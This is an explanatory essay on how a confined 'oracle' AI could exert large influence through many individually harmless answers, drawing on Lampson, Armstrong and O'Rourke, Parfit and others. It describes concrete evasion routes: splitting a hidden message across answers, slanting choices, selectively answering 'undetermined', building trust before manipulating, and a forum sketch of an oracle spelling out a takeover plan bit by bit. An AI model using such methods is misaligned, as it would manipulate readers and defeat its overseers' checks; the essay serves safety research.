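# Cumulative Influence of a Confined AI Across Many Separately Harmless Answers

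## Confined AI systems and the limits placed on single answers

A confined AI is an AI system that can affect the outside world only through its answers to people's questions. It has no internet connection, cannot operate machinery and cannot send messages on its own. Researchers in AI safety have proposed confinement as a way to get useful work from a system that may be more capable than its makers and may not share their aims. Most of the precautions they suggest apply to one answer at a time. The worry is that thousands of answers, each harmless alone, could together steer the people who read them. Cumulative influence is the combined effect of many answers on what readers believe and do, where a reader is anyone who sees an answer, whether or not they asked for it.

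The field's vocabulary is loose. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" interchangeably. In the literature, an oracle is a confined AI that only answers questions. An operator is a person who runs or questions a confined AI. Most of the literature directly on this topic is theoretical and concerns hypothetical, highly intelligent systems, so its conclusions do not automatically apply to today's models.

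### Lampson's confinement problem

The idea of confining a program is older than the worry about AI. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a program written by someone else. The program needs the data to do its job, but the customer wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data on, especially to the program's owner. Lampson called the task of constraining a program in this way the confinement problem.

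Lampson listed ways such a program might leak data. It could store the data and hand them over when its owner next called it, write them to a file, or send a message. It could encode them in the bill, since the owner has to receive a copy, though restricting the bill's format reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. It could even vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program running at the same time can read a message from changes in the machine's performance. Lampson called this last kind of path, which nobody intended to carry information, a covert channel. He pointed out that with a suitable code, any effect on performance, however small, would be enough to get the data through.

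Lampson's remedies start from the rule that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Forbidding such a program to call any other program would then be enough to confine it, but he thought this "quite impractical" because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. His more practical proposal lets the caller determine whatever the program puts into the remaining channels. Where that is too burdensome, a customer who can tolerate some leakage may accept a limit on how much information the covert channels can carry.

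The memoryless rule and the bound on capacity both return in the proposals for AI, but the danger is in a different place. In Lampson's case, the output to the caller is what the customer paid for, and the danger lies in what reaches third parties. With a confined AI, the danger lies in the output to the caller, which Lampson left open. He did allow that a program might fail to perform as advertised, but he observed that the dissatisfied customer then at least has incorrect outputs as evidence. Slant is a consistent tendency to choose, among acceptable answers, those that favour one outcome. It leaves no incorrect outputs as evidence, because every answer chosen this way is acceptable by definition.

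### Why the answer channel has to stay open

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They thought such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one, but that it "still remains potentially dangerous".

The philosopher David Chalmers argued that perfect confinement of an AI is impossible, or at least pointless. He considered AI systems that live inside a simulated world from which nothing can get out, an ideal he called the leakproof singularity. A system that has no effect on people is of no use or interest to them, but somebody must at least observe it, and the first observation already leaks some information. He added that information would also have to be kept from leaking in, since a superintelligent system with access to human texts could model its observers and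 work out what would persuade them to release it. Chalmers still expected isolation to hold for a time with early and less capable systems, and he thought it almost certainly safer than giving the system a body.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe the same difficulty in terms of answers, since even an AI in a perfect box can affect the world through the answers it gives. In their simple formal model, the oracle receives a question and picks one output from a set {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}. Every oᵢ ends the episode, while e eventually leads to the oracle's release, which earns the highest possible reward. Any system that maximises reward and can identify e will choose it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that an output like e exists, but do not show that it does for any real system. They say they assume the worst on purpose, because a design that is safe in the hardest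 case will be safe in easier ones.

The limited evidence for the assumption comes from role-play. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI and persuaded people playing its gatekeepers to let him out, although they stood to gain money by refusing. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) reports that others have replicated the result. These informal games between humans provide some evidence about whether a skilled talker can persuade a guard, but almost none about whether a long series of unremarkable answers can shift what a population believes.

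An answer can also change the world without persuading anybody to release the AI. Suppose an oracle predicts that a share will rise, and investors who read the prediction bid up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated this effect with 26 fictional companies. When a prediction is public, a company's profit equals 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6, and for which the oracle predicts 6, therefore makes 7.8. The percentages are assumptions, not measurements of real markets, but they illustrate how a sincere forecast can alter what it forecasts.

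### Limits on single answers

If the channel must stay open, the natural response is to narrow it. A per-answer limit restricts or checks each answer without regard to the others. The tightest limit commonly discussed permits only "yes" or "no". Armstrong and O'Rourke think either word is highly unlikely to bring about an oracle's release. Allowing a third reply, "undetermined", for questions that have no settled answer raises the most information one reply can carry from 1 bit to about 1.6 bits.

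The yes/no oracle is the extreme case of what Armstrong and O'Rourke call the low-bandwidth oracle. In the general design, the operator draws up a fixed list of allowed answers, after making sure that none of them could lead to escape, and the system can only pick from it. If the list has 32 entries, each answer carries at most 5 bits. To allow more general replies, the operator can estimate K, the size of the shortest message that could do harm, and put every message shorter than K on the list. The safety of the design then depends on that estimate. Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that an operator who is unsure of K may have to use a much smaller list than would be ideal.

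Picking from a list is useful only if the system has a reason to pick well. In one of their examples L is a list of companies, and the question is which company's stock will do best over the coming week. The reward for naming company o is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the place that company o takes in the week's ranking. The best performer earns a reward of 1 and the worst earns 0; with eleven companies on the list, naming the one that comes third earns 0.8. The operator reads the answer, waits out the week, pays the reward and closes the episode. The reward must also be episodic, meaning that it counts only the current answer and nothing after it.

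Another kind of per-answer limit applies to the question. Since people read the low-bandwidth oracle's answer before the outcome is known, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose true answer does not depend on anyone's hearing it. Failing that, they ask that a question be "top answer preserving". Let ∅ stand for a blank reply. A question has this property if the answer with the highest expected reward when the oracle stays silent is also the answer with the highest expected reward when it speaks:

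argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)), with o′ ranging over L.

The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely, because the oracle then determines the outcome instead of predicting it. The stock market example comes close to this if enough investors hear the answer.

Narrow questions can still be important. For example, an operator who wants to know which research project on a list is most likely to succeed can fund both the project the oracle names and another drawn at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the comparison to be "entirely subjective". This greatly widens the range of usable questions, but it also ties the reward to the operator's opinion, which the oracle's answers can influence.

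Finally, a person or program can review each reply before it goes any further, and can withhold it or shut the system down. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy's container includes runtime checks called tripwires, which halt the system when it seems to be malfunctioning. They warn that an image could carry a hidden message, and their later guidelines suggest adding noise to outputs to destroy such messages. But a human reviewer could be influenced by the replies they read. For this reason, Babcock and colleagues advise in the 2016 paper against any two-way conversation with an untrusted system past some level of intelligence. Beyond a still higher level, they would have developers treat even its log files with great care.

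### From one answer to many

All these limits make a system less useful. Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures into light, medium and heavy according to how far they hinder the development and use of a system. Restricting the output to a few multiple-choice questions is heavy on this scale. They call it effective, but say that it would "severely hamper" the system's usefulness. An operator who has accepted such a tight limit can recover some of that usefulness by asking more questions. Twenty yes/no answers are enough to single out one item from a list of a million. The tighter the limit on each answer, the more answers it takes to get anything done, and a per-answer limit does not cap their number.

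Researchers studying oracle AIs recognized early that answering many questions gives a system more opportunities to exert influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke credit the 2012 paper with identifying several routes to release, including blackmail, bribery, and answers that "subtly affect the world" until the AI gets out. In their own paper, they write that unless the reward is episodic, an oracle might give a series of outputs "all safe when considered individually" that become dangerous in combination.

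They feared escape, an event that either happens or does not. Cumulative influence is broader, since readers' beliefs may shift a long way while the system stays confined. It is also harder to notice when there are many operators and many sessions (a session is one run of the system, from its start or reset to its end). An operator who sees forty answers out of forty thousand cannot detect a slant that is clear only across the full set.

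Four safeguards apply to the whole body of answers. A query budget caps the number of answers, or the total information in them, over a set period. A reset, also called memory wiping, returns the system to a fixed earlier state so that it keeps nothing from past answers. A cross-session audit examines many answers together to find patterns that no single answer shows. An audience limit restricts how many people, or what kinds of people, may see the answers.

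### Who argues for containment now

The researchers who developed these designs made modest claims for them. Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2017 that containment is a tool for testing systems until their makers can give them more robust safety properties, and "not a long-term solution." They cite Vernor Vinge's view that confinement is "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, reports general agreement that restricting a system's environment is at best a temporary measure.

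Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, is a prominent industry advocate of containment. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) called containment necessary, defined "contain" as "secure and control", and admitted that nobody he had met could say how to guarantee it for a system that keeps getting smarter than people. That December he told Bloomberg that containment and alignment were "red lines" for the release of superintelligent tools, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. In January 2026 he gave containment priority, writing on X that "You can't steer something you can't control" and adding that alignment without enforceable limits amounts to "asking nicely". NDTV Profit covers the post in *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*.

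By September 2026 Suleyman was applying the argument to a competitor. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, reports his charge that the way Anthropic trains its Claude models could make AI impossible to control. The underlying claim is that a model trained to think of itself as having rights may be harder to switch off. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman*, an account of a long interview, reports that Suleyman himself has called this a hypothesis that needs experimental testing. His position also has a commercial side. Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* describes the concern for safety as genuine, but notes that Microsoft's customers want reliability more than superintelligence.

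Suleyman uses "containment" somewhat differently from how the oracle papers use "confinement". In the interview, he explains it as reducing a system's autonomy, deciding which tools it may use and keeping it inside its intended environment. His example is a group of about 1,200 OpenAI agents that traded messages on an unauthorised board during a security test. About 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. Those agents caused damage by acting on other computers, which a confined AI cannot do. A system could meet all the requirements Suleyman gives in that interview and still answer questions from the general public all day.

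His own plans point that way. In the 2025 essay he promises a personalised AI companion for everyone who wants one, and looks forward to models that reach "billions of users". The assistants now in wide use are not confined AI systems in the sense defined above. They have tools such as web search and code execution, many of them carry memory between conversations, and they have a mass audience. Studies of how these assistants sway their users are therefore evidence about how answers affect readers, which is one part of the worry. They cannot show how well a confined system's limits would hold, because the assistants do not operate under those limits.

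## How answers that are harmless one by one can do harm together

An operator who approves an answer as harmless could mean one of three things. An inert answer has no effect on what anyone believes or does, whatever other answers people receive. A negligible answer has some effect, but one too small to matter. A conditionally harmless answer, like half the combination to a safe, does no harm unless people also receive certain other answers.

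The difference matters once there are many answers. Ten thousand inert answers do no more harm than one, but ten thousand negligible answers may do a great deal, and two conditionally harmless answers may be enough to cause harm. Someone who examines a single answer on its own cannot tell which kind it is.

### Parfit's harmless torturers

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised the best-known case of negligible acts for his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In McMahan's retelling (*Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, 2021), a thousand people each have a button that sends a shock too weak to feel through the same thousand victims for eight hours. They all press at once, and every victim spends eight hours in agony. Parfit compares these people with traditional torturers, each of whom gives a thousand such shocks to a single victim. The suffering is identical, and Parfit thinks the two groups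 act equally wrongly. But in the button case, as the New Statesman (2025) puts it, a prosecuting barrister can no longer argue that each torturer made one victim's life perceptibly worse.

It is tempting to call each shock inert, but a thousand inert shocks would not hurt. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, explains the case by separating the physical impact of an act from the harm that somebody experiences. In his simplified version, n torturers raise the voltage on one victim from 0 to 1,000 volts, each adding 1,000/n. Every press raises the voltage. If n is large enough, however, the victim cannot tell any level from the one just before it. Write h(k) for the victim's experience after k presses, and ~ for "feels the same as". Then

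h(0) ~ h(1), h(1) ~ h(2), …, h(n − 1) ~ h(n), but not h(0) ~ h(n).

Spiekermann argues that this is not a contradiction, because "feels the same as", unlike "equals", does not always carry over from one step to the next. A row of colour patches can pass from green to orange even though nobody can tell any two adjacent patches apart, and he thinks pain works the same way.

An operator who watches readers' opinions can make a similar mistake. If she compares each week only with the week before, she may see no difference and conclude that opinions have not changed. To detect the change, she has to compare the latest week with a fixed starting point or use an instrument finer than her own judgement. Spiekermann imagines the victims watching a precise voltmeter, which shows the rise that they cannot feel.

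A check on single answers cannot allow for this by assigning each answer its share of the eventual harm, because working out that share requires knowing how many other answers there will be and what they will contain. A check that uses this information is no longer a per-answer limit. Spiekermann discusses two proposals for assigning shares, and this problem remains even if one of them is right. Jonathan Glover held that if a hundred acts are necessary for a detectable harm, each act has caused a hundredth of it. Shelly Kagan argued that at some press the victim's answer to "are you in pain?" must change from no to yes, so every press has some chance of being the one that changes it. Spiekermann finds Glover's argument weak, and he objects to Kagan that the victim's answer can change even though the levels of pain before and after the change feel alike.

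Parfit offered two explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. If pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, each torturer adds a little to the pain of a thousand people, which is a large amount in total. If it cannot, no torturer harms anybody, and the wrong must lie in what they do as a group. Parfit (1988) later gave up the appeal to groups in *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, where he maintained that the effects of single acts are always enough to explain such cases.

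To show why neither explanation satisfies him, McMahan imagines a thousand people he calls the Inflictors, who each give a barely perceptible shock to a thousand victims. No two Inflictors share a victim, so a million people suffer a slight annoyance and nobody suffers agony. Each Inflictor causes as much total pain as a harmless torturer, whose shocks McMahan also makes barely perceptible. But he judges what the Inflictors do to be much less serious, because none of them contributes to a great harm to anyone.

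Adding up many small effects is therefore a poor way to estimate the damage. A million slightly misleading answers about unrelated matters resemble the work of the Inflictors, while a million answers that all bear on one belief or decision resemble the work of the torturers.

A confined AI is in one respect an easier case than Parfit's, which is hard because each torturer acts only once. Spiekermann sets aside harms such as carbon emissions because the same person contributes to them repeatedly. A short drive may have no noticeable effect, but we can judge everything the driver emits in a year. We can likewise judge everything a single AI has said. The case becomes harder if many copies give the answers, or if the operator resets the system after each answer.

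An answer can also seem to have no effect because the other answers were enough without it. Suppose that thirty favourable answers would persuade a company's board to approve a project, and the board receives forty. The board would still approve if any one of them were removed, so an investigator who checks the answers one at a time will find that none of them was needed for the approval.

Parfit's draft has a more everyday version, in which helpers pour pints of water into a cart for wounded men in the desert. While the cart has room, every pint gives each man an extra drop, but once it is full, another pint only makes a pint overflow. Parfit calls the effect overdetermined in such cases and distinguishes them from cases where every act makes a very small difference. Each of the forty answers is harmless because the others are present, unlike a conditionally harmless answer, which is harmless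 only if the others are absent.

### Two coordinates for one laser

The clearest example of conditional harmlessness in the AI literature comes from an attempt to build safer systems. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, look for a way to make a powerful AI do a task without changing anything else of importance. They give it the goal

U = u − μR,

where u measures success at the task, R is a penalty for impact, and μ sets how heavily the penalty counts. One of their ways to measure impact is to describe the world by a huge number of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Let V be a full set of values for these facts, X the event that the AI is switched on, and ¬X the event that it stays off. The penalty is then the largest difference that switching it on makes to the probability of any V:

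R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|.

A low-impact AI is of little use when the task requires a large effect. If an asteroid were heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it, the AI would not aim the laser, because saving the planet is a very large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein propose using two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice gives the x-coordinate of the target, and her impact penalty is calculated as if Bob were off. In that case the laser would miss because it had no y-coordinate, so giving the correct x-coordinate would change almost nothing. Bob gives the y-coordinate, and his penalty is likewise calculated as if Alice were off. Since both are actually on, the laser receives both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

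Armstrong and Levinstein propose this arrangement as a way to get a large effect that people want, and they think it still rules out dangerous extras, such as something harmful hidden in a coordinate. Each AI's penalty covers harm that its output could cause while the other AI is off, but neither penalty covers harm that needs both outputs, because Alice is mostly indifferent to what happens when Bob is on, and Bob to what happens when Alice is. The arrangement would therefore allow a joint disaster as well as the rescue of the planet.

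Near the end of their paper, Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge the general problem that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact, even if no single one does. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but they say this patches one problem and doesn't prove that there are no others.

Another of their designs has the same problem over time. An AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and its operator later announces whether that stock outperformed all the rest. A random pick would succeed one time in a thousand, so one success is not especially strange, and the design keeps the AI's effects close to those of a lucky random pick. If the operator uses the system every week, each success still resembles something that could have happened without the AI, but five in a row do not. A random picker would succeed two weeks running once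 in a million attempts, and five weeks running once in 10¹⁵.

### Assembly

Acceptable answers can accumulate in at least five ways. The simplest is assembly, in which pieces that do nothing separately have an effect once somebody puts them together.

Armstrong and O'Rourke explain why an operator who has approved a list of answers has not approved their combinations. Suppose she is confident that no 5-bit message can do harm, so she gives the oracle a list L with 32 entries. But her question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. She might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. She then reads a pair of entries, and the set of all such pairs, L × L, has 32 × 32 = 1,024 members, one for each 10-bit message. If any 10-bit message is dangerous, it is in L × L, even though nothing in L is dangerous.

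The number of possible sequences grows very quickly with the number of answers. Four answers from the same list can form about a million sequences, and ten can form about 10¹⁵, far more than any reviewer could read. Ten bits can specify about two letters of the alphabet, which is probably too little to do much damage, but a hundred answers carry up to 500 bits, enough for a short sentence of ordinary text.

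Armstrong and O'Rourke advise the operator to check the first half of the answer, reward the oracle that gave it, and shut that oracle down before asking the next one for the second half. If she cannot check the first half until she has the second, each oracle has an opportunity to supply part of a dangerous message, and both gain if the message gets them released. The best questions are therefore those that break into parts she can verify one at a time. This precaution removes the reward for colluding, but L × L still contains the same pairs, so the list will not stop a harmful pair that comes up for some other reason.

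Checking answers one at a time, however thoroughly, cannot rule out a hidden message split across several of them. Suppose the message is one bit, Q. The first answer is H, a fair coin toss written as 0 or 1. The second is 0 if H and Q are the same and 1 if they differ. Each answer alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever Q is, so it carries no information about Q, but anyone who has both can work out Q. Cryptographers use this method to split a secret between two people.

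However, somebody has to put the pieces together. If the two answers go to readers who never share them with each other, Q stays hidden. The pieces usually also have to be the right ones in the right places, and a single wrong coordinate is enough to make the laser miss.

### Drift

A slant needs no such precision. Suppose that each answer moves opinion on some matter by a small amount e, towards one side or the other. If the directions are independent and equally likely, most of the movements cancel. The average total is zero, and after N answers the typical distance from zero is about e√N. If every movement goes the same way, the total is eN. For N = 10,000 and e = 0.01, the two figures are

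e√N = 0.01 × 100 = 1 and eN = 0.01 × 10,000 = 100.

No single movement is larger in the second case than in the first. The whole difference comes from the shared direction.

For example, suppose 10,000 people are choosing between two options, and each reads one answer that changes their probability of voting for the first option by 0.01. If the direction of each change is random, the expected number of votes for that option typically shifts by about one. If every answer raises the probability, the expected number rises by 100. The other option loses the same number, so the answers could reverse a defeat by fewer than 200 votes.

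Like each of the Inflictors' victims, each of these readers is affected only slightly, by a change of one percentage point. But unlike those victims, the readers make a decision together, so small effects on each of them can add up to a large effect on all of them.

Even a weak slant will outweigh chance if there are enough answers. If 51% of the movements go one way and 49% the other, the expected total after 10,000 answers is 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2, twice the typical size of the random total. After a million answers, the expected total is 200, while the random total has typically grown to only about 10.

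Chance can still have large consequences. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes differently partly because of it, and changes the result. They do not want to count this as high impact, because any number of minor events could have swung an election that close. They want to measure the change that somebody could have predicted. A slant shared across many answers makes their combined effect predictable in this sense, although the effect of any one answer may be lost among everything else that influences the reader.

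The formula eN assumes that the thousandth answer has as much effect as the first. Parfit's draft describes a more realistic pattern, in which the first acts each add the same amount, later ones add less, and beyond some point further acts add nothing. Once everyone who could be persuaded has been, more answers of the same kind make no difference. The effects must also last long enough to accumulate. So eN is an upper bound for this simple model, and only observing real readers can show how far below it the true total is.

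### Silence, trust and the next question

Influence can also come from what a system leaves out. In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described an oracle that answers "undetermined" to questions of its choosing. Suppose ten equally strong findings bear on whether a medicine works, five in favour and five against. A reader who starts at even odds and hears all ten should end at even odds. An oracle might instead report the five favourable findings and one unfavourable one, and answer "undetermined" to the other four questions. If each finding shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, the reader ends at odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, that the medicine works.

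All six reported findings are true. The four refusals are false if the oracle knows the answers, but a reviewer who doesn't know them cannot easily prove it, and many questions really are unsettled. People also tend to see a refusal as cautious. A reader who suspected the oracle of withholding bad news could allow for it, so this form of influence works only on people who believe its refusals.

The same answer has more influence on a reader who trusts its source more. Suppose a reader knows nothing about an oracle and estimates its reliability by Laplace's rule of succession. After s correct answers and no wrong ones, she estimates the probability that the next answer is correct as (s + 1)/(s + 2). She then asks a yes/no question on which she has no opinion. If it is her first question, she gives the answer a probability of 1/2, so it doesn't change her view. If the oracle has already been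 right 98 times, she gives the same answer a probability of 99/100. The 98 correct answers were harmless and probably useful, but they gave the ninety-ninth much more power to do good or harm. Because correct answers build this trust, operators cannot prevent the effect simply by rejecting bad answers.

An answer can also affect which question the operator asks next. Suppose an investigation has ten points at which she chooses between two lines of inquiry, and she would otherwise be equally likely to choose either. Her chance of following any particular path to its end is then one in 1,024. If each answer makes one line sound slightly more inviting, raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the probability of the favoured path rises to 0.6¹⁰, or about one in 165. A reviewer who checks whether each answer was a good reply to its question may find nothing wrong, because the influence lies in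 which questions the operator went on to ask. The operator could prevent this by writing all her questions in advance, but then she could not follow up on what she learns.

These forms can reinforce one another. For example, e grows as trust grows, so a late answer moves a reader further than an early one with the same slant. Selective silence can hide the evidence that would have corrected the drift.

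### The argument in five premises

The worry about cumulative influence can now be stated as an argument:

1. Useful answers change what readers do.
2. For many questions, several acceptable answers are available.
3. The system's choices among acceptable answers lean the same way.
4. The effects of its answers last, and they combine.
5. A check on one answer, without regard to the others, cannot reveal this.

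Therefore, a system can pass every check on its single answers and still have a large cumulative influence on its readers.

The argument fits drift most closely. Assembly also requires room for choice, effects that combine, and a check that covers only one answer at a time, but it doesn't require a lean across thousands of answers, since two suitable pieces may be enough. Premise 3 is the most contentious because it concerns how the system makes its choices and whether they could lean one way without a goal that spans many answers. Premise 4 is a claim about human psychology. An operator can try to make premise 2 false by leaving the system no room for choice.

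Premise 1 is false if it means that every useful answer changes somebody's behaviour. People consult an oracle in order to act on what it tells them, but a doctor may ask for a second opinion, hear that her diagnosis was right, and carry on as she had planned.

Decision theory supports a more careful version. Let u be the value of the outcome. The value of asking a question before choosing an action a is

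value of asking = E[max E(u | a, answer)] − max E(u | a),

where each maximum is over the available actions and the outer E averages over the answers that might come. If the same action would be best whatever the answer, the two terms are equal and the question is worth nothing for that decision. So a question is worth asking, as a guide to action, only if at least one possible answer would change what the reader does. The doctor's question was worth asking because the answer might have been that she was wrong.

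Answers influence even people who want them for their own sake. A mathematician may read a proof only for enjoyment, but it still changes what she believes, and cumulative influence covers beliefs as well as actions. An operator who asks only test questions is also influenced, because she uses the replies to decide what to do with the system.

Armstrong and Levinstein face the same problem in trying to make a low-impact AI useful. One method is to set μ, the weight on the impact penalty, so high that the AI does nothing, and then lower it until the AI begins its task. They warn that there may be no safe setting in between, because people may report and discuss the mere fact that the AI has done something, which could affect AI development and even economic policy. In another design, they exclude the content of the AI's message from the penalty so that the message can have a large effect,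 but they add that this does not make it safe. For a confined AI, this would exclude nearly all the effects that matter from the penalty.

So the careful version of premise 1 holds, and at least some of a useful system's answers must have effects. The premise does not establish how large those effects are. Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that nobody knows how easy it is to manipulate people through answers. They suggest that news aggregators that feed users stories reinforcing their existing views are already very weak manipulative oracles, but they cite no measurement of the effect. e might be 0.01 in some settings and a thousand times smaller in others.

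### What follows from the premises

The argument is valid if premise 4 requires the effects to last and to combine on the same belief or the same decision, as the torturers' shocks fall on the same victims. A system that slightly favours one brand of paint, one route to the airport and one spelling of a surname has produced three small effects with no meaningful sum. Under this strict reading, and with enough answers, premises 1 to 4 imply a large total effect, and premise 5 implies that the checks do not catch it.

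A stricter check could catch some slanted answers one at a time, such as a reply that praises one product extravagantly. But if an even-handed system would sometimes have given the same answer, that answer alone cannot prove a slant. A stricter standard of acceptability helps by leaving fewer answers to choose from, which makes e smaller, but the remaining choices can still all lean the same way.

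A confined AI's readers also have other influences, some of which may push them the same way. Parfit considered a single torturer who gives a small shock to victims already in pain from natural causes. McMahan thinks that he acts just as wrongly as a harmless torturer. Spiekermann disagrees about cases in which the rest of the harm is already fixed, and compares them to pouring a pint of water into a flood. Their disagreement matters much less for 10,000 answers from one system than for one answer that repeats what everybody already thinks, because the 10,000 can have a large combined effect whatever else people hear.

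Limits on individual answers are therefore not enough. Relying on them alone assumes that if each answer is safe, all of them together must be safe, and one possible counterexample refutes that inference. The pair of coordinates and the vote are both counterexamples, and neither depends on how any existing system behaves.

Cumulative influence can do good as well as harm. Suppose a medical oracle, choosing among equally accurate ways to explain a prescription, always picks the one that makes patients more likely to finish the course. The arithmetic is the same as in the vote, but the patients end up healthier. To predict harm, one would need evidence that a particular system's choices lean towards a bad outcome, that the effects persist, and that nothing else cancels them out.

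## Whether the system needs a goal that spans many answers

The argument's third premise is that a system's choices among acceptable answers lean the same way. A long-term goal, meaning one whose success depends on what happens after many answers, could cause this slant. So could an incentive created by training, which may reward the system for changing the people or events it has to predict. The slant could also be a bias that serves no goal, such as a habit picked up from training data.

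Suppose an oracle advises investors, and over a year its answers favour mining companies. It might want the mining industry to grow. Or training might have reinforced its forecasts about mining because they came true more often once investors acted on them. Or its training data might have contained many enthusiastic articles about mining. Investors buy the same shares in all three cases. But if the operator bans questions about mining, a system that wants the industry to grow has a reason to look for another way to help it, while a system that is merely biased does not.

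### A long-term goal

People often propose oracles in the hope that a system which only answers questions needs no goals. Yudkowsky (2008) rejected this idea in *Dreams of Friendliness*. He argued that to answer hard questions well, a system has to decide what information to gather, which methods to try and which reply to pick, and that this requires something that works like a goal of answering well. He may be right about powerful systems, but a goal of answering the current question well covers only that question. To explain a slant across thousands of answers, a goal would have to extend beyond each one.

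Even an aim as innocent as accuracy could become a goal that spans many answers. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle that maximises its total accuracy over every prediction it will ever make. It does best when people ask it many easy questions in quick succession, while an oracle that minimises its total inaccuracy does best if people stop asking. Both would gain from giving answers that change what people ask next, even if those answers were somewhat less accurate.

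*A Proof Against Oracle AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong by a user called aiiixiii in March 2020, sketches how an AI could pursue a long-term goal through yes/no answers alone. The oracle is superintelligent and aims to maximise some function φ. At first it always answers correctly, so people come to trust it. At some point it works out the best procedure for maximising φ. Any finite procedure corresponds to a string of 0s and 1s, which yes/no answers to questions like "is the first bit 1?" can spell out. The oracle therefore has to fit the procedure somewhere into its long record of answers. People who trust it, and who cannot see as far ahead, carry out the procedure without realising where it leads. If the oracle falters and loses their trust, it can go back to answering correctly until they trust it again.

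One commenter doubted that anybody would ask "is the first bit 1?", let alone ask for every bit that follows, and thought this would be easy to prevent. Another replied that a bad actor might deliberately request, one bit at a time, a program to take over the world. That is a real weakness of yes/no oracles, but the goal in this case belongs to the user, so the example does not support the sketch.

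The oracle also has less freedom than the sketch suggests, because most questions have only one correct answer. It can choose a bit without error only when "yes" and "no" are both acceptable. If that is true of one question in twenty, a 1,000-bit procedure takes about 20,000 questions, and somebody would still have to pick out the right 1,000 answers and read them as a procedure.

A plan made of ordinary advice avoids these difficulties. Operators ask whether to fund a project, trust a test result or hire a candidate. If an operator follows the oracle's advice at a series of such decisions, its answers determine her course, and nobody has to decode anything. But the oracle must still care where that course leads. Another commenter asked how building an oracle could have made it want some distant result. In the sketch, the oracle's desire for such a result is only an assumption.

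### Episodic reward

Armstrong and O'Rourke try to rule out such a motive through the reward, and call it "crucial" that a low-bandwidth oracle's reward be episodic. Suppose their stock-picking oracle will face 100 questions, with an expected reward of 0.7 on each. A slightly worse first answer would reduce its reward by 0.1 but lead the operator to ask easier questions afterwards, raising the expected reward on each to 0.75. An oracle that maximizes the sum of its rewards would give the worse answer, because it would lose 0.1 and gain 99 × 0.05 = 4.95. An episodic oracle maximizes only the current reward, so it has no reason to accept that loss, or to build up trust for later use.

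It is less clear how a developer could make sure that a system cares only about the current reward. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's forum post about the research, a reader asked whether he was just assuming that the AI would "play nice". Armstrong answered that the designers give the oracle its utility function, so in theory they can make that function episodic, and can train the oracle episodically if it needs training.

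This is a good answer for a system that pursues whatever goal its designers write down, but a trained system may fit its training data perfectly while following a different rule. Rubi and Johannes imagine an oracle trained on historical records, whose outcomes its predictions could not have affected. A system that considers only the current prediction would do as well on those records as one that would manipulate later questions if it had the chance, so performance on the records cannot distinguish the two. They find it plausible that the short-sighted system emerges by default, but they know of no way to guarantee this or test for it.

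A short horizon is not always enough either. In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned that a system with a short horizon can still serve a long-term aim through repeated short-term goals. Suppose an oracle is rewarded each day only for getting readers to agree with it slightly more in the evening than they did that morning. It never plans for tomorrow, but agreement rises for as long as the oracle runs, just as it would under a long-term plan. A developer therefore has to check what the oracle is rewarded for as well as how far ahead the reward looks. The protection also fails if separate runs of the system can coordinate.

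### Incentives that training can reveal

A learning system can acquire a slant from training even if nobody meant to reward one. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study systems whose behaviour changes the data they later receive. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning more about its readers or by changing them so that they are easier to predict.

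Krueger and colleagues distinguish whether an incentive is present, whether it is hidden or revealed, and whether the system pursues it. People tend to confuse these. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is hidden if the system would not learn the behaviour more often than chance, however long it trained, and revealed if it would. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. In these terms, episodic reward is an attempt to hide an incentive that is still present.

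Two very simple tests were built to find out when hidden incentives stay hidden. In one, a program plays a game against its own past self, choosing in each round to cooperate or defect. Defecting raises the current reward by 1/2 but lowers the next one by 1. A program that counts only the current reward should always defect, and programs trained in the ordinary way nearly always did.

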